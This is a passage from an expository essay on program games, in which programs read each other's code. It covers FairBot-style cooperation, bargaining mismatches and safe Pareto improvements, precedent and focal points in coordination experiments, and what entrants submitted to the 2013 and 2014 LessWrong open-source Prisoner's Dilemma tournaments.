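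The result depends partly on which programs are available. The researchers also tried a set of ten, adding two programs that cooperate with everyone except one target. One of them defects only if its opponent's text is exactly that of FairBot. With these additions, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The program that targets FairBot cannot exploit it, because FairBot defects in return, but it shows that a program can be written to defect against a well-known text. It would cooperate with a FairBot that was worded differently, because it checks for an exact match.

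These simulations show that a population can reach full cooperation without settling on a single program. They don't predict what two independent designers will submit, because the populations adjust over many encounters, while the designers may get only one attempt.

### A game with two good outcomes

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, in which both players get 3. Many real negotiations have several. Consider a game in which two players can split the gains from a joint project according to division A or division B. Each player's program accepts one of them:

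| | Player 2 accepts A | Player 2 accepts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts B** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

A program can also accept neither division, in which case both players get 1. Both players prefer either division to no agreement, but player 1 likes A best and player 2 likes B best. Unlike mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither division treats the players alike.

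A designer who wanted to adapt proof-based FairBot to this game would have to build one of the divisions into it:

```
search for a proof that the other program accepts division A
if a proof exists: accept division A
otherwise: accept neither
```

Two programs of this type agree on A even if their wording differs, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. But suppose player 2 submits a version with B in place of A. The A version never accepts B, so the B version finds no proof that it does and accepts neither option. The A version likewise finds no proof that the B version accepts A. Both players get 1, even though they chose the same design and understood it perfectly.

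Simulation doesn't solve this either. Suppose player 1's program accepts A with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice, while player 2's program does the same with B. A chain of simulations then ends in A if it stops at player 1's program and in B if it stops at player 2's, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it ends in cooperation whichever program stops it.

Player 1's program starts its own chain, so the chain can stop in that program on any odd-numbered call. The probability that it ends in A is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.81² + …, or about 0.53. Player 2's program likewise accepts B with probability 0.53. The two chains use separate random numbers, so the programs agree slightly less than half the time, and each player expects about 2 points. If the players had agreed on a division in advance, they would have averaged 3.

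Making a program more flexible can backfire, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 gives the principals 3 and 1 points, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and each gets 0.

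One possible program requests its owner's favourite slot but accepts the other player's favourite if the opposing program always requests it. If you think the other player will probably submit this flexible program, your best choice is to submit one that always requests your own favourite. But if both players reason this way, they miss the meeting, because each is wrong about what the other will submit.

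### Making a mismatch cheaper

Players who can't be sure of matching can try to limit the harm if they fail to match. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed doing this with safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement changes the players' strategies so that, whatever they would originally have done, nobody ends up worse off and in some cases somebody ends up better off. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

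DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. Each player starts with the program they would otherwise have submitted, called the default program, and wraps it in a procedure:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default program.
2. Work out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, find the outcome that this program would accept in its place, which must leave neither player worse off.
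4. If the other program would accept the same replacement, play it. Otherwise, keep to the defaults.

Suppose the default programs are the A and B versions of FairBot, which would leave both players with 1. If both wrappers replace this result with a fair coin toss between A and B, each player gets 3 on average. (The programs must see the same toss, which the model allows.)

Players might refuse to renegotiate for fear of weakening their bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the wrapper never lowers a player's expected payoff, as long as the player is certain that the other program won't punish the wrapper. That is, the other program must treat the wrapped program just as it would have treated the default, unless the two successfully renegotiate. This seems plausible, since it is hard to see what anyone would gain by punishing the wrapper. But a program that accepts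 only exact copies would break the assumption, because the wrapper changes the program's text.

The players still have to choose the same replacement, and they may disagree about it as they did about the division. Player 1 might propose a lottery that picks A three times out of four, worth 3.5 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2. Player 2 might propose the reverse. Because the proposals differ, the programs return to their defaults and both players get 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

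DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program accepts a set of replacements instead of one. The programs then choose from the outcomes that appear in both sets. In the two-division game, player 1's set could contain every improvement that gives player 2 at most 2 points, including A, and player 2's set could contain every improvement that gives player 1 at most 2. The best outcome in both sets gives each player 2 points. A lottery can produce it by choosing A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time, and the mismatch payoffs of 1 point per player the remaining half.

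Player 1 loses nothing by offering this. If player 2's set includes A, the programs will choose A, since everything else in player 1's set is worse for at least one player and better for neither. But if player 1 also offered the fair coin toss, a player 2 who would have accepted A would have a reason to remove A from their set and get the coin toss instead. So the guarantee is only 2 points each, even though the coin toss would give both players 3.

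In general, the theorem guarantees each player at least their lowest payoff among the outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In the two-division game, this raises the mismatch payoff from 1 to 2. The guarantee relies on assumptions about the players' beliefs, including that player 2's program won't respond to the larger set by removing outcomes that player 1 wants.

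The programs also need a shared rule for picking one outcome when their sets have several in common. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to disagree about this rule, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under any rule. They compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language. A well-known published rule could help, since both players would be willing to follow it. The programs must also be able to recognise each other as renegotiating programs, so they still need some agreement on format.

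### Code, family and division

Designers may need to agree on the exact code, on a family of compatible designs, or on how to divide the gains. The cost of failing to agree is different in each case:

| What the designers must agree on | Example of agreement | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact code | Two identical texts of Cooperate with Copies get 3 each | Two different wordings get 1 each |
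| Family of designs | Proof-based FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot get 3 each | Proof-based FairBot gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0 |
| Division of gains | Two A versions of FairBot get 4 and 2 | An A version and a B version get 1 each, or at least 2 each if they can renegotiate as described above |

Agreeing on the exact code is hardest, because there are unlimited possible wordings. But if both players submit the same published text, they have also agreed on a design and on any division written into it. Agreeing on a family is much easier, since designers can choose different members and still cooperate, but it leaves the division open.

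A precedent would therefore need to specify different things in different games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, designers would only need to expect each other to use some tolerant design with compatible settings. In the two-division game, a famous paper that described FairBot without specifying which division to build in would leave them with the original problem of which division to choose.

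## How a precedent makes one option stand out

A famous paper can settle the choice between programs only if each designer expects the other to follow it. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how people can form such expectations without talking. Much of his explanation relies on precedent, an earlier, known choice that leads people to expect the same choice again.

### Lewis's account

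In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut out without warning after three minutes. To resume the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Either could ring, but if both rang or both waited, they failed to connect. By custom, the original caller rang back.

Lewis starts with people who meet a coordination problem for the first time. Having no better basis for choosing, they might pick whichever option stands out. They might also expect others to do this, or expect others to expect it, and any mixture of these can lead them to the same choice. Lewis treats precedent as one source of salience, as Sugden recounts in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. A solution stands out because people reached it last time.

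Suppose Ann rings Ben in Oberlin and the line goes dead. On Lewis's account, Ben can reason like this:

1. In the earlier cut-offs that Ben remembers, the caller rang back, the other person waited, and the call resumed.
2. Ann also lives in Oberlin, so her experience has probably been similar.
3. Ann probably sees the same pattern in it, so she will expect to be the one who rings.
4. Ben should therefore wait.

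If both reason this way, the call resumes and they have another precedent for next time. Lewis relies on the observation that people tend to repeat what worked before when they have no strong reason not to, and he doesn't claim that logic requires them to.

Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, reconstruct the beliefs that this reasoning needs. Game theorists usually define common knowledge as an endless list, in which Ann knows something, Ben knows it, Ann knows that Ben knows it, and so on. The list doesn't explain how anyone comes to know all this, but Lewis's theory does. It starts from a public fact, such as the town's history of telephone calls. Everyone must have reason to believe this fact, and it must give them reason to think that everyone else believes it too. The fact must also suggest to each person what the others will do. People must also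 draw conclusions in similar ways, so that each can work out what the others will infer.

### Whether standing out is a reason

Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argues that salience by itself gives a rational person no reason to act. In her example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has four buttons: red, blue, yellow and purple. They go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. Both then hear a radio report about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, clothes and food are all red because that is the President's favourite colour.

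Red now stands out, and both prisoners know it. Sally should press red if Joe will, but whether Joe will depends on what he expects Sally to do. Reasoning from his side brings her back to the question of what she should do. Gilbert concludes that this circular reasoning never gives either of them a first reason to press red.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing the salient option is the only way to coordinate, or at least the most reliable one. Gilbert replies that pressing blue would work just as well if both prisoners did it. Red is more reliable only if people already tend to press it, and the prisoners don't know whether they do. They know only the payoffs, that both of them are rational, and that red stands out.

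In another of her examples, the radio reports that both prisoners have a phobia of red and will do anything to avoid it. Red would then stand out even more, but it would be the one colour not to press. Programs can also be famous as ones to avoid. For example, CooperateBot appears throughout the literature on program games, mostly as a program that others can exploit.

Gilbert accepts that beliefs about other people's habits would solve the problem, and one reply to her builds on this. It uses level-by-level reasoning, which economists call cognitive hierarchy theory. Some people choose without thinking about the other player, others choose the best response to those people, and so on. Suppose Sally thinks there is a 10% chance that Joe will press red on impulse, and that otherwise he is equally likely to press any of the four buttons. He then presses red with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25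 = 0.325, and each other colour with probability 0.225. So Sally should press red, even though she thinks Joe probably isn't acting on impulse.

Gilbert finds something disturbing about a version of this in which everyone acts for reasons but believes that everyone else acts on impulse. They would coordinate perfectly, but they would all be wrong about each other. She thinks it more likely that most people feel drawn to the salient option themselves and see no reason to resist.

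The other main reply is team reasoning. A person who reasons as a member of a team asks "what rule would be best for us if we both followed it?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?" Sally and Joe would both do well under the rule "choose the colour that stands out", so each follows it. Gilbert would object that Sally benefits from the rule only if Joe follows it too. Team reasoning avoids this objection by dropping Gilbert's assumption that each person chooses separately, based on what they expect the other to do. Bardsley and Ule (2016), in *Focal Points Revisited*, therefore describe it as a departure from individualistic choice theory. They add that people clearly do coordinate on focal points, but how they do so isn't firmly established.

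The two theories suggest different advice for program designers. A designer who reasons level by level tries to predict which program a less thoughtful designer would submit. A team reasoner looks for a rule that picks out one program and that the other designer could find independently.

### Picking, guessing and matching

Someone asked to write down any year might choose their birth year, but to match a stranger's answer, they would do better to write the current year. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, introduced a way to separate these kinds of choice in experiments. One task is to pick any option, which measures what comes to mind. Another is to guess what somebody else picked, and a third is to choose the same option as another person who is also trying to match. Experimenters have since replicated and extended this work many times. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng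 (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, conclude that people find focal points easily when all ways of matching pay the same.

This ability has limits. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024), Gneezy and Rottenstreich gave students at the University of California, San Diego, sets of three names: two American presidents and one Chinese city. Some students first picked a name freely and then earned $5 if they guessed what a counterpart had picked. Others earned $5 if they and a counterpart chose the same name. In a fourth task, students earned $5 for matching on the name that an earlier participant had judged different from the other two. Everyone received the names on cards and shuffled them, so they couldn't coordinate by choosing the first on a list.

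The city is the odd one out in every set. The table shows how many students chose it in each task:

| Names on the cards | Picked the city | Guessed the city | Chose the city to match | Named the city as different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% |

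When all three names were fairly obscure, most students used the city to coordinate, and two students chosen at random would have matched 47% of the time. When all three were famous, they would have matched only 33% of the time, no better than chance. The students could easily identify the name that was different when asked to, but when the names were famous, many of them chose either Lincoln or Washington, which divided their choices.

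The same thing happened in a pilot study with airlines that the students neither liked nor disliked. When asked which of American, United and jetBlue was the odd one out, 82% named jetBlue. When they had to match, 40% chose American, 40% United and only 20% jetBlue.

Cooperate with Copies could have the same problem. Suppose two well-known papers print different texts of the program, and a third text is less famous but clearly the shortest. Designers could all choose the shortest, but if they behave like these students, they will split between the two famous ones. Making a second text famous would then reduce coordination. However, students choosing between cities and presidents are very different from specialists choosing programs, who might be more used to looking for a rule such as "take the shortest".

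The three tasks also require different things of a designer. The instruction "Write a good program for this game" is closest to free picking. It doesn't test what the same designer would submit if told to match a stranger.

### Precedents in repeated games

Gneezy and Rottenstreich also tested what happens when people can see others' earlier choices. In one treatment, 152 participants played the same matching game for seven rounds. The options were the actors Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver, and each match paid $1. Participants had a new anonymous partner each round, and after every round they saw how the choices had split across their whole session.

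The median rate of matching across the sessions rose from 37% in the first round to 85% in the last. Participants mostly switched to whichever name had been most common at the start, so different groups could settle on different actors. The share who chose Driver, the odd one out, fell from 22% to 13%. A slight lead in the first round was enough to produce a strong convention without anyone needing to discover a clever rule.

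Precedents helped very little when the options changed. Another 114 participants played six games with other options before they came to the one with the actors. One of the six had Honda, Toyota and the Pacific Ocean. Every game had two similar options and one that was different, but participants matched only 34% of the time in the final round, when they chose among the actors.

A precedent can also fade if people gain by departing from it. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) had groups of 12 people play a bargaining game in which each player demanded a number of lottery tickets. Both players got what they demanded if the two demands were compatible, and nothing otherwise. They first played ten practice games against a computer, whose demands moved towards one of four solutions from bargaining theory. They then played 40 games against each other with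 changing partners.

The practice games set a precedent for all four solutions, and groups began the real games close to the solution they had seen. They then moved away from two of the solutions in small steps, until nobody could gain even a fraction of a ticket by changing their demand. One of these two solutions gave each player about 4 tickets, and the second gave one player about 10 and the other about 2. Afterwards, the typical participant described roughly the division their own group had reached as the fair one.

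The two failed precedents were not quite equilibria of the game people were playing. A pair of FairBots is an exact equilibrium, so designers who started there would not have that reason to leave. Programs are also less prone to drift. Binmore and colleagues note that a focal point may be harder to dislodge when people choose between a few separate options, as in earlier coordination experiments by John Van Huyck and co-authors. For example, a population can't move gradually from driving on the left to driving on the right.

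In both experiments, people had played the game themselves before the precedent guided them, though in one experiment they had played only against a computer. Precedents that arise without an experimenter are harder to interpret. The economist AlUbeidli finds evidence that they partly reflect the players' own attitudes to risk. If a cautious group keeps making the cautious choice, the reason may be its members' temperament as well as its history.

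### Discussion instead of use

The Oberlin telephone users had a precedent that people in the same position had already used successfully. A published design is usually a precedent that has only been discussed. The paper describes a program and proves what it would do, but readers seldom learn of independent designers who submitted it and cooperated as a result.

The most important part of Lewis's account is therefore missing. A proof that two FairBots cooperate shows what will happen if both designers submit FairBot, but there are similar proofs for PrudentBot and for every possible text of Cooperate with Copies. None of these proofs is evidence that anyone will submit the program it covers, so a designer who has only the proofs is in the same position as Sally in her cell. A record of ten earlier games in which most people submitted FairBot would be evidence about what people do, which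 Sally lacks. A designer who has never submitted a program also can't rely on the habit of repeating a past success.

Published scientific papers partly meet Lewis's requirement that people share an acquaintance with the precedent. Two specialists can each guess that the other has read the well-known papers, but each must also expect the other to make the same guess about them. In Gilbert's example, the prisoners know that the same loudspeaker reaches both cells. A paper that each designer happens to have read alone provides a weaker basis for shared expectations than the loudspeaker, while a paper that the organisers cite in the rules of the game would be about as good.

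The likeness between the old case and the new one holds up best, because anyone who plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma with readable programs faces the exact problem the papers describe. The participants in San Diego, by contrast, would have had to stretch an analogy from cars to actors.

Discussion can help players coordinate without any history of use, at least when it comes from one of them. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by the economist Russell Cooper and co-authors, in which two players had to match but preferred different ways of matching. One way gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other reversed these amounts. The pair reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19% of games. This rose to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message about their intended choice, and to 62% when the first player merely chose earlier, even though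 the second player couldn't see the choice.

Unlike a paper by a third party, a message from the other player is direct evidence of what that player means to do. Most papers on program games don't even recommend that readers submit a particular program. A paper by the other designer would be much closer to a message, especially if that designer had said they intended to use the program it described.

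### What counts as the same choice

No two situations are exactly alike, so following a precedent means deciding which features to repeat. Lewis pointed out that there are always innumerable ways to extend a pattern. "The caller rings back" fits what callers in Oberlin have done so far, but so does "the caller rings back until next Tuesday, and after that the caller waits". Precedents are useful only because people tend to notice the same few patterns and ignore the rest.

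Sugden uses the example of a newcomer to Oberlin to show how following a precedent can go wrong. The newcomer has been cut off during four phone calls. He had made all four, and each time he rang back and got through. He might describe the pattern as "I ring back" or as "the caller rings back". Both fit all four cases, but they conflict the first time he is cut off during a call that somebody else made. The first description may come to his mind more easily, but the second is a better guide, because a whole town is unlikely to follow a rule about him in particular, whereas everyone can tell who made a call.

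A reader of a paper on FairBot faces a similar problem. The paper contains one program, but the reader could take the precedent to be any of these:

| What the reader takes the precedent to be | What the reader submits | Result against a working proof-based FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| This exact text | A copy of the text | Both cooperate |
| A program that searches for a proof of cooperation | A version in the reader's own words | Both cooperate, if the searches are long enough and the axioms are suitable |
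| A program that cooperates with its own copies and punishes defectors | Possibly Cooperate with Copies | Both defect |

The third description is accurate, since FairBot does both things, but it is too broad because it also fits a program that defects against FairBot. The middle description is safe because FairBot tolerates differences in wording.

For Cooperate with Copies, only the first description works, and following it can be hard. Papers often print programs in informal notation that no computer can run, so each reader has to make small choices in translating it. A reader who understands the idea will probably ignore details such as line breaks, even though the match depends on them.

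Following Sugden's advice to the newcomer, a designer should prefer a description that the other person could also have arrived at, rather than one like "the way I usually write this program". The description "the text printed in the paper" may meet this test if a runnable version exists and both people know of it.

### When the precedent favours one side

Coordinating on a precedent is harder when the players disagree about the best outcome. The web appendix to *The Power of Focal Points is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) gives the instructions for a game in which two people each choose the letter X or Y. They win money only if they choose the same letter. In the basic version, each wins $5 for matching on either letter. In the other versions, one player wins slightly more for matching on X and the other for matching on Y.

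Isoni and colleagues report the results. The last column is the chance that two players picked at random would match:

| Payoffs for matching | Players who chose X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents removed most of the effect, and the players who stood to gain more from X were less likely to choose it than the other players. With the larger differences, most players in both positions chose the letter that paid them more. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found broadly similar results with other amounts of money. Raising the stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the salient letter when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

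The unequal payoffs seem to have changed what players expected of each other, and not only what they wanted. In the version with $5 and $10, a player who gets only $5 from X earns $5p on average by choosing X and $10(1 − p) by choosing Y, where p is the probability that the other player chooses X. X is at least as good for that player if p is 2/3 or more. In the basic version 76% of players chose X, so if people had expected the same behaviour here, both players would have done best to choose X.

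The bar is higher still in the two-division game from the previous section, which pays the players 4 and 2 under division A, 2 and 4 under B, and 1 each for a mismatch. Suppose a well-known paper uses division A, and player 2 believes with probability p that player 1's program will accept A and otherwise that it will accept B. Player 2's expected payoffs are:

- Accept A: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p
- Accept B: 1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

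Accepting A is at least as good as holding out for B when 1 + p ≥ 4 − 3p, or p ≥ 3/4. Player 2 should therefore hold out for B unless they are at least 75% sure that player 1 will follow the paper. Player 1, who prefers A, needs to be only 25% sure that player 2 will accept it.

The impulsive choosers who helped Sally and Joe are less useful here. In the kidnapping case, even a small chance that Joe would press red on impulse made red the best choice. Suppose player 2 thinks that some designers follow the paper automatically and that the rest are equally likely to accept A or B. At least half of all designers would then have to follow the paper automatically for the probability of A to reach 3/4.

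The two players must also agree on who is player 1. In Oberlin, both people knew who had made the call. A paper that gives the larger share to "the first player" doesn't help two designers who have no agreed order, since each could claim to be first.

Player 2 could benefit from a precedent for A, even though A favours player 1. Without a precedent, the game has a symmetrical equilibrium in which each program accepts its owner's favourite division with probability 3/4 and the other division with probability 1/4. The programs then match only 3/8 of the time, and each player expects 1.75 points. If both programs follow the precedent, player 2 gets 2 points.

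## How prominent the designs are, and what independent designers have chosen

A published design can work as a precedent only for people who have read it and agree on which program to take from it.

Recent introductions to program games present text comparison first, then proof, then simulation. Cooper and colleagues begin with CliqueBot, explain that it fails when someone rewords it, move on to proof-based FairBot, and end with ε-grounded FairBot as the one that is easy to implement. Levine, writing for mathematicians in September 2026, follows the same order, as does Glass's history of the field in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (August 2026).

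Sources differ in how much space they give each design. Levine presents FairBot's cooperation with itself as a theorem and says he finds it deeply surprising. He gives simulation one paragraph, where he explains the small probability of acting without simulating but does not name ε-grounded FairBot. His chapter on program games leaves out PrudentBot and CIMCIC. Critch and colleagues (2022) cover a different set of designs, mostly proof-based programs such as DUPOC, CUPOD and CIMCIC.

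A designer who wants to submit "the famous one" has at least three candidates. CliqueBot is usually introduced first, FairBot has the celebrated theorem, and simulation is the approach recommended for practical use. Confusing FairBot with simulation does no harm, because they cooperate with each other. CliqueBot is riskier because it defects against both, and nearly every reader will have read about it. However, the papers present it mainly to show its flaws (Levine calls it "a poor citizen"), so I doubt that many readers would take it as advice.

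CliqueBot, which LaVictoire (2014) says is named for the "clique" of identical programs it cooperates with, also keeps reappearing. A commenter on an internet forum proposed it again in 2013 as "AbsolutismBot", long after theorists had published it. The idea seems obvious enough to occur to people without a famous text, but that does little to help their programs cooperate, because both programs must have the same text.

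### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen, a member of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, ran an open tournament there for programs that could read each other's code. The tournament is about the closest thing to a field test of what independent designers choose.

Each entrant wrote a function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Every program played every other program once. If both cooperated, each got 2 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the other got none. The entrant with the highest total won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

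These rules made Cooperate with Copies useless. Programs did not play against themselves, each person or team could enter only once, and nobody could copy another entrant's code. One participant posted a template for a clique, but the ban on copying ruled that out too.

The proof-based designs were new but already public. Barasz and colleagues released a preprint on LessWrong in June 2013, a few weeks before the July deadline, and the archived version of their paper dates from January 2014. People in the discussion thread cited the paper's proofs and mentioned PrudentBot by name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author, joined in. Another commenter advised against attempting a proof-based entry, because it would have to contain a theorem prover that could reason about itself and about the opponent's prover.

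Simulation had more support. Six years before Oesterheld published ε-grounded FairBot, a participant called solipsist posted pseudocode for the same design under the name "MimicBot". Another participant, So8res, publicly urged everyone to write MimicBots. He also announced that his own program would look near the start of an opponent's code for a condition leading to cooperation, and defect if it found none.

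The entrants therefore had a public recommendation of one design, and Myerson argues that such a recommendation can make an equilibrium focal. They could also talk to each other for weeks, so coordinating was much easier for them than for two designers who can't communicate.

### What people entered

Mennen received 21 entries. The comments on his results post, Mennen (2013), *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, describe enough of them for a rough classification:

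| What the program did | Entries |
|---|---|
| Chose at random, ignoring the opponent's code | 4 |
| Always cooperated | 3 |
| Simulated the opponent and copied it, with additions (one is included on the strength of its name, "Mimic--") | 4 |
| Used a variation on PrudentBot | 1 |
| Cooperated only with the programs that always cooperate, and otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 1 |
| Did something else, or nobody described it clearly | 8 |

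So about a quarter of the entries visibly resembled one of the cooperative designs in the literature. Nobody reported entering a search for proofs.

All four authors who described such an entry changed the design. BloodyShrimp's program checked whether an opponent's code changed length when it ran, to exploit MimicBots that simplified themselves after a few calls. HonoreDB's program first tested the opponent against a disguised DefectBot. Selbram added a check that the opponent could properly reproduce its own code, and the resulting program never cooperated in an official match.

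The PrudentBot variation came from nshepperd, who dropped the test against DefectBot. The remaining condition was roughly "they cooperate with us if we cooperate", which is close to the condition Critch and colleagues published as CIMCIC nine years later. The program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a standard Scheme command in an ordinary way.

Selbram wrote afterwards that they had expected many more MimicBots and much more mutual cooperation. BloodyShrimp had overestimated the number of complex programs. Both had followed the technical discussion closely and seem to have assumed that the entrants would be like the people in it.

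One person who had read the same thread drew the opposite conclusion and wrote a program that always cooperates. They guessed that the sophisticated programs would all cooperate with a simple cooperator but might fail to cooperate with each other. Always cooperating was a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about compatibility, but it worked badly because too many opponents defected against everyone or chose at random.

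The sample program printed in the rules may have been a more effective precedent. It cooperated if the opponent would cooperate with one particular CooperateBot, and BloodyShrimp found that a surprising number of entries ran simple tests like this one. We can't tell how many entrants took the idea from the sample. But every entrant had reason to read the rules and to assume that the others had too, which made the sample a better basis for shared expectations than a paper that some of them might know.

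### Whether ignoring the code was the best choice

Glass writes that in 2013 analysis of the opponent's code failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. Mennen confirms the facts. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36, and all three programs chose at random, the winner's with a bias towards defecting. (Glass cites Fallenstein for the tournament, but Mennen ran it.)

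The ranking owed a lot to luck, though. Each pair of programs met only once, and the three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 despite behaving identically. One participant later ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Entrant | Official score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 |
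| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 |

Random play has no special advantage against a program that simulates its opponent. Suppose a random program cooperates with probability p, and its opponent runs it once and copies the result. Each then cooperates with probability p, independently of the other, so the random program averages 2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p points. It would get 2 points by always cooperating. Sy's program, which according to one commenter cooperated about 20% of the time, would average only 1.2. Its advantage came from opponents that cooperated no matter what, against which it would average 2.8.

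The rerun doesn't support the cooperative designs either. Quinn's program is the one in the table that waited nine seconds and defected, and selbram's behaved almost like DefectBot. The average score was 29.4. All 21 entrants would have scored 40, one point more than the official winner, if every pair had cooperated, and 20 if every pair had defected.

Skill also limited what people could submit. Several entrants barely knew Scheme, and one who entered a constant cooperator had built more complex programs in Python but couldn't translate them in time. A simple entry is therefore weak evidence that its author found the simple design obvious.

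This obstacle is smaller now for ε-grounded FairBot, because a designer can start from Oesterheld's 2018 Lisp version. That version is a quine, as Mennen's rules required of any program that used its own text. The bare design would still need a timer in such a contest, because an opponent can stall until the ten seconds run out. Several of the 2013 simulators included one for this reason. A working implementation shows that the design can be built, but not how many strangers would choose it.

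### The 2014 tournament and its built-in simulator

A different organiser, who posted as tetronian2, ran the 2014 tournament under different rules. Programs played 100 rounds against each opponent and had access to the earlier rounds. Entrants wrote in Haskell, though the organiser offered to translate descriptions into code for regular forum members who didn't know the language. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again in the same way until one program was left or the survivors tied. The organiser repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

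Programs could no longer read each other's code, but they could call a supplied function that ran the opponent on any invented history of moves, with a time limit, and returned its move. This ruled out Cooperate with Copies and proof-based FairBot, since both need the opponent's code. Entrants also no longer had to write the timers and quines that had caused so much trouble the year before.

Eleven programs took part, and eight of them used simulation. Researchers had proposed three methods without settling on one, but here the organiser's choice of tools led most entrants to the same method. Glass reads the built-in simulator as a response to the failures of 2013. The organiser explained the choice of Haskell more modestly, saying that its type system made it easy to restrict what programs could do, and described hiding the source code as deliberate.

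In 963 of the 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the end and tied by cooperating with each other throughout. Overall, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third. According to the organiser, all three worked in a similar way, simulating the opponent to see whether it would punish a defection, then cooperating if it would and defecting if it wouldn't.

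Three people had thus written different but compatible programs without copying one design. Their shared tools and incentives may explain this as well as any shared reading could. They had also discussed strategy in public beforehand. Over 100 rounds, a program can learn about its opponent from earlier moves, whereas in a single round it has only the opponent's code.

The literature is strongest on proof-based FairBot, but neither tournament shows whether designers who could easily submit it would expect each other to do so. In 2013, people in the discussion knew the FairBot paper, but it was only weeks old and a proof search was very hard to build. The lack of one among the entries may reflect that difficulty rather than what people expected of each other. In 2014, the rules made proofs about an opponent's code impossible.

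### Passwords

A third contest produced a cruder solution. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament on Manifold, a prediction-market site. Many people wrote programs that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a particular string, which they took to mean "I will cooperate with you", and defected otherwise.

Filan remarks that this doesn't quite make sense if you think about it hard. A defector can paste in the string as easily as anyone else, so the test gives no protection, whereas CliqueBot's comparison of the whole text does. But a password is much easier to match than a complete program, lets designers write the rest of their code however they like, and takes almost no computing time.

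In 2013, one person had already proposed cooperating with any program whose code contained a certain ten-digit number, and another with any program that had the same first 117 characters. Somebody soon pointed out that a program could keep the required opening and undo its effect later. Designers also still have to agree on a string, since any would do. Filan doesn't explain how the Manifold entrants settled on theirs, so it isn't clear whether they found a focal point or somebody announced one.

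### A prize for beating the field

All this evidence comes from people who were trying to win. In the program games of the earlier sections, a designer who gets 3 points is equally satisfied whether the other player gets 3 or 0. But in a tournament with one prize, lowering a rival's score by a point can be worth as much as raising your own by one.

Quinn's nine-second delay, for example, was meant to make opponents that simulated it run out of time, so that they would get nothing instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Quinn gained no points from this directly. In 2014, TatForTit defected against CheeseBot near the end of a match. According to CheeseBot's author, CheeseBot lost 5 points as a result and TatForTit lost 2. Giving up points to make an opponent lose more makes sense in an elimination contest, but it would be foolish if each program's only goal were to maximize its own score.

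The prize also gives entrants a reason to avoid well-known designs. A well-known design is attractive to designers who want to match others, because others may be using it, but designers who want to beat them can exploit it, as BloodyShrimp's trap for MimicBots shows. Tournament entrants are therefore likely to submit well-known designs less often than designers who are paid for their own results, so the quarter found in 2013 probably underestimates how often that second group would choose them. The weeks of open discussion have the opposite effect, and with 21 and 11 entries from a single forum, we can't tell which effect is larger.

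### Tit for Tat, famous for winning

The best-known design in this area is Tit for Tat, which was written for a related game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which programs see each other's past moves but not each other's code. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. Axelrod invited game theorists to the first, which had over a dozen entries, and the second had more than 60.

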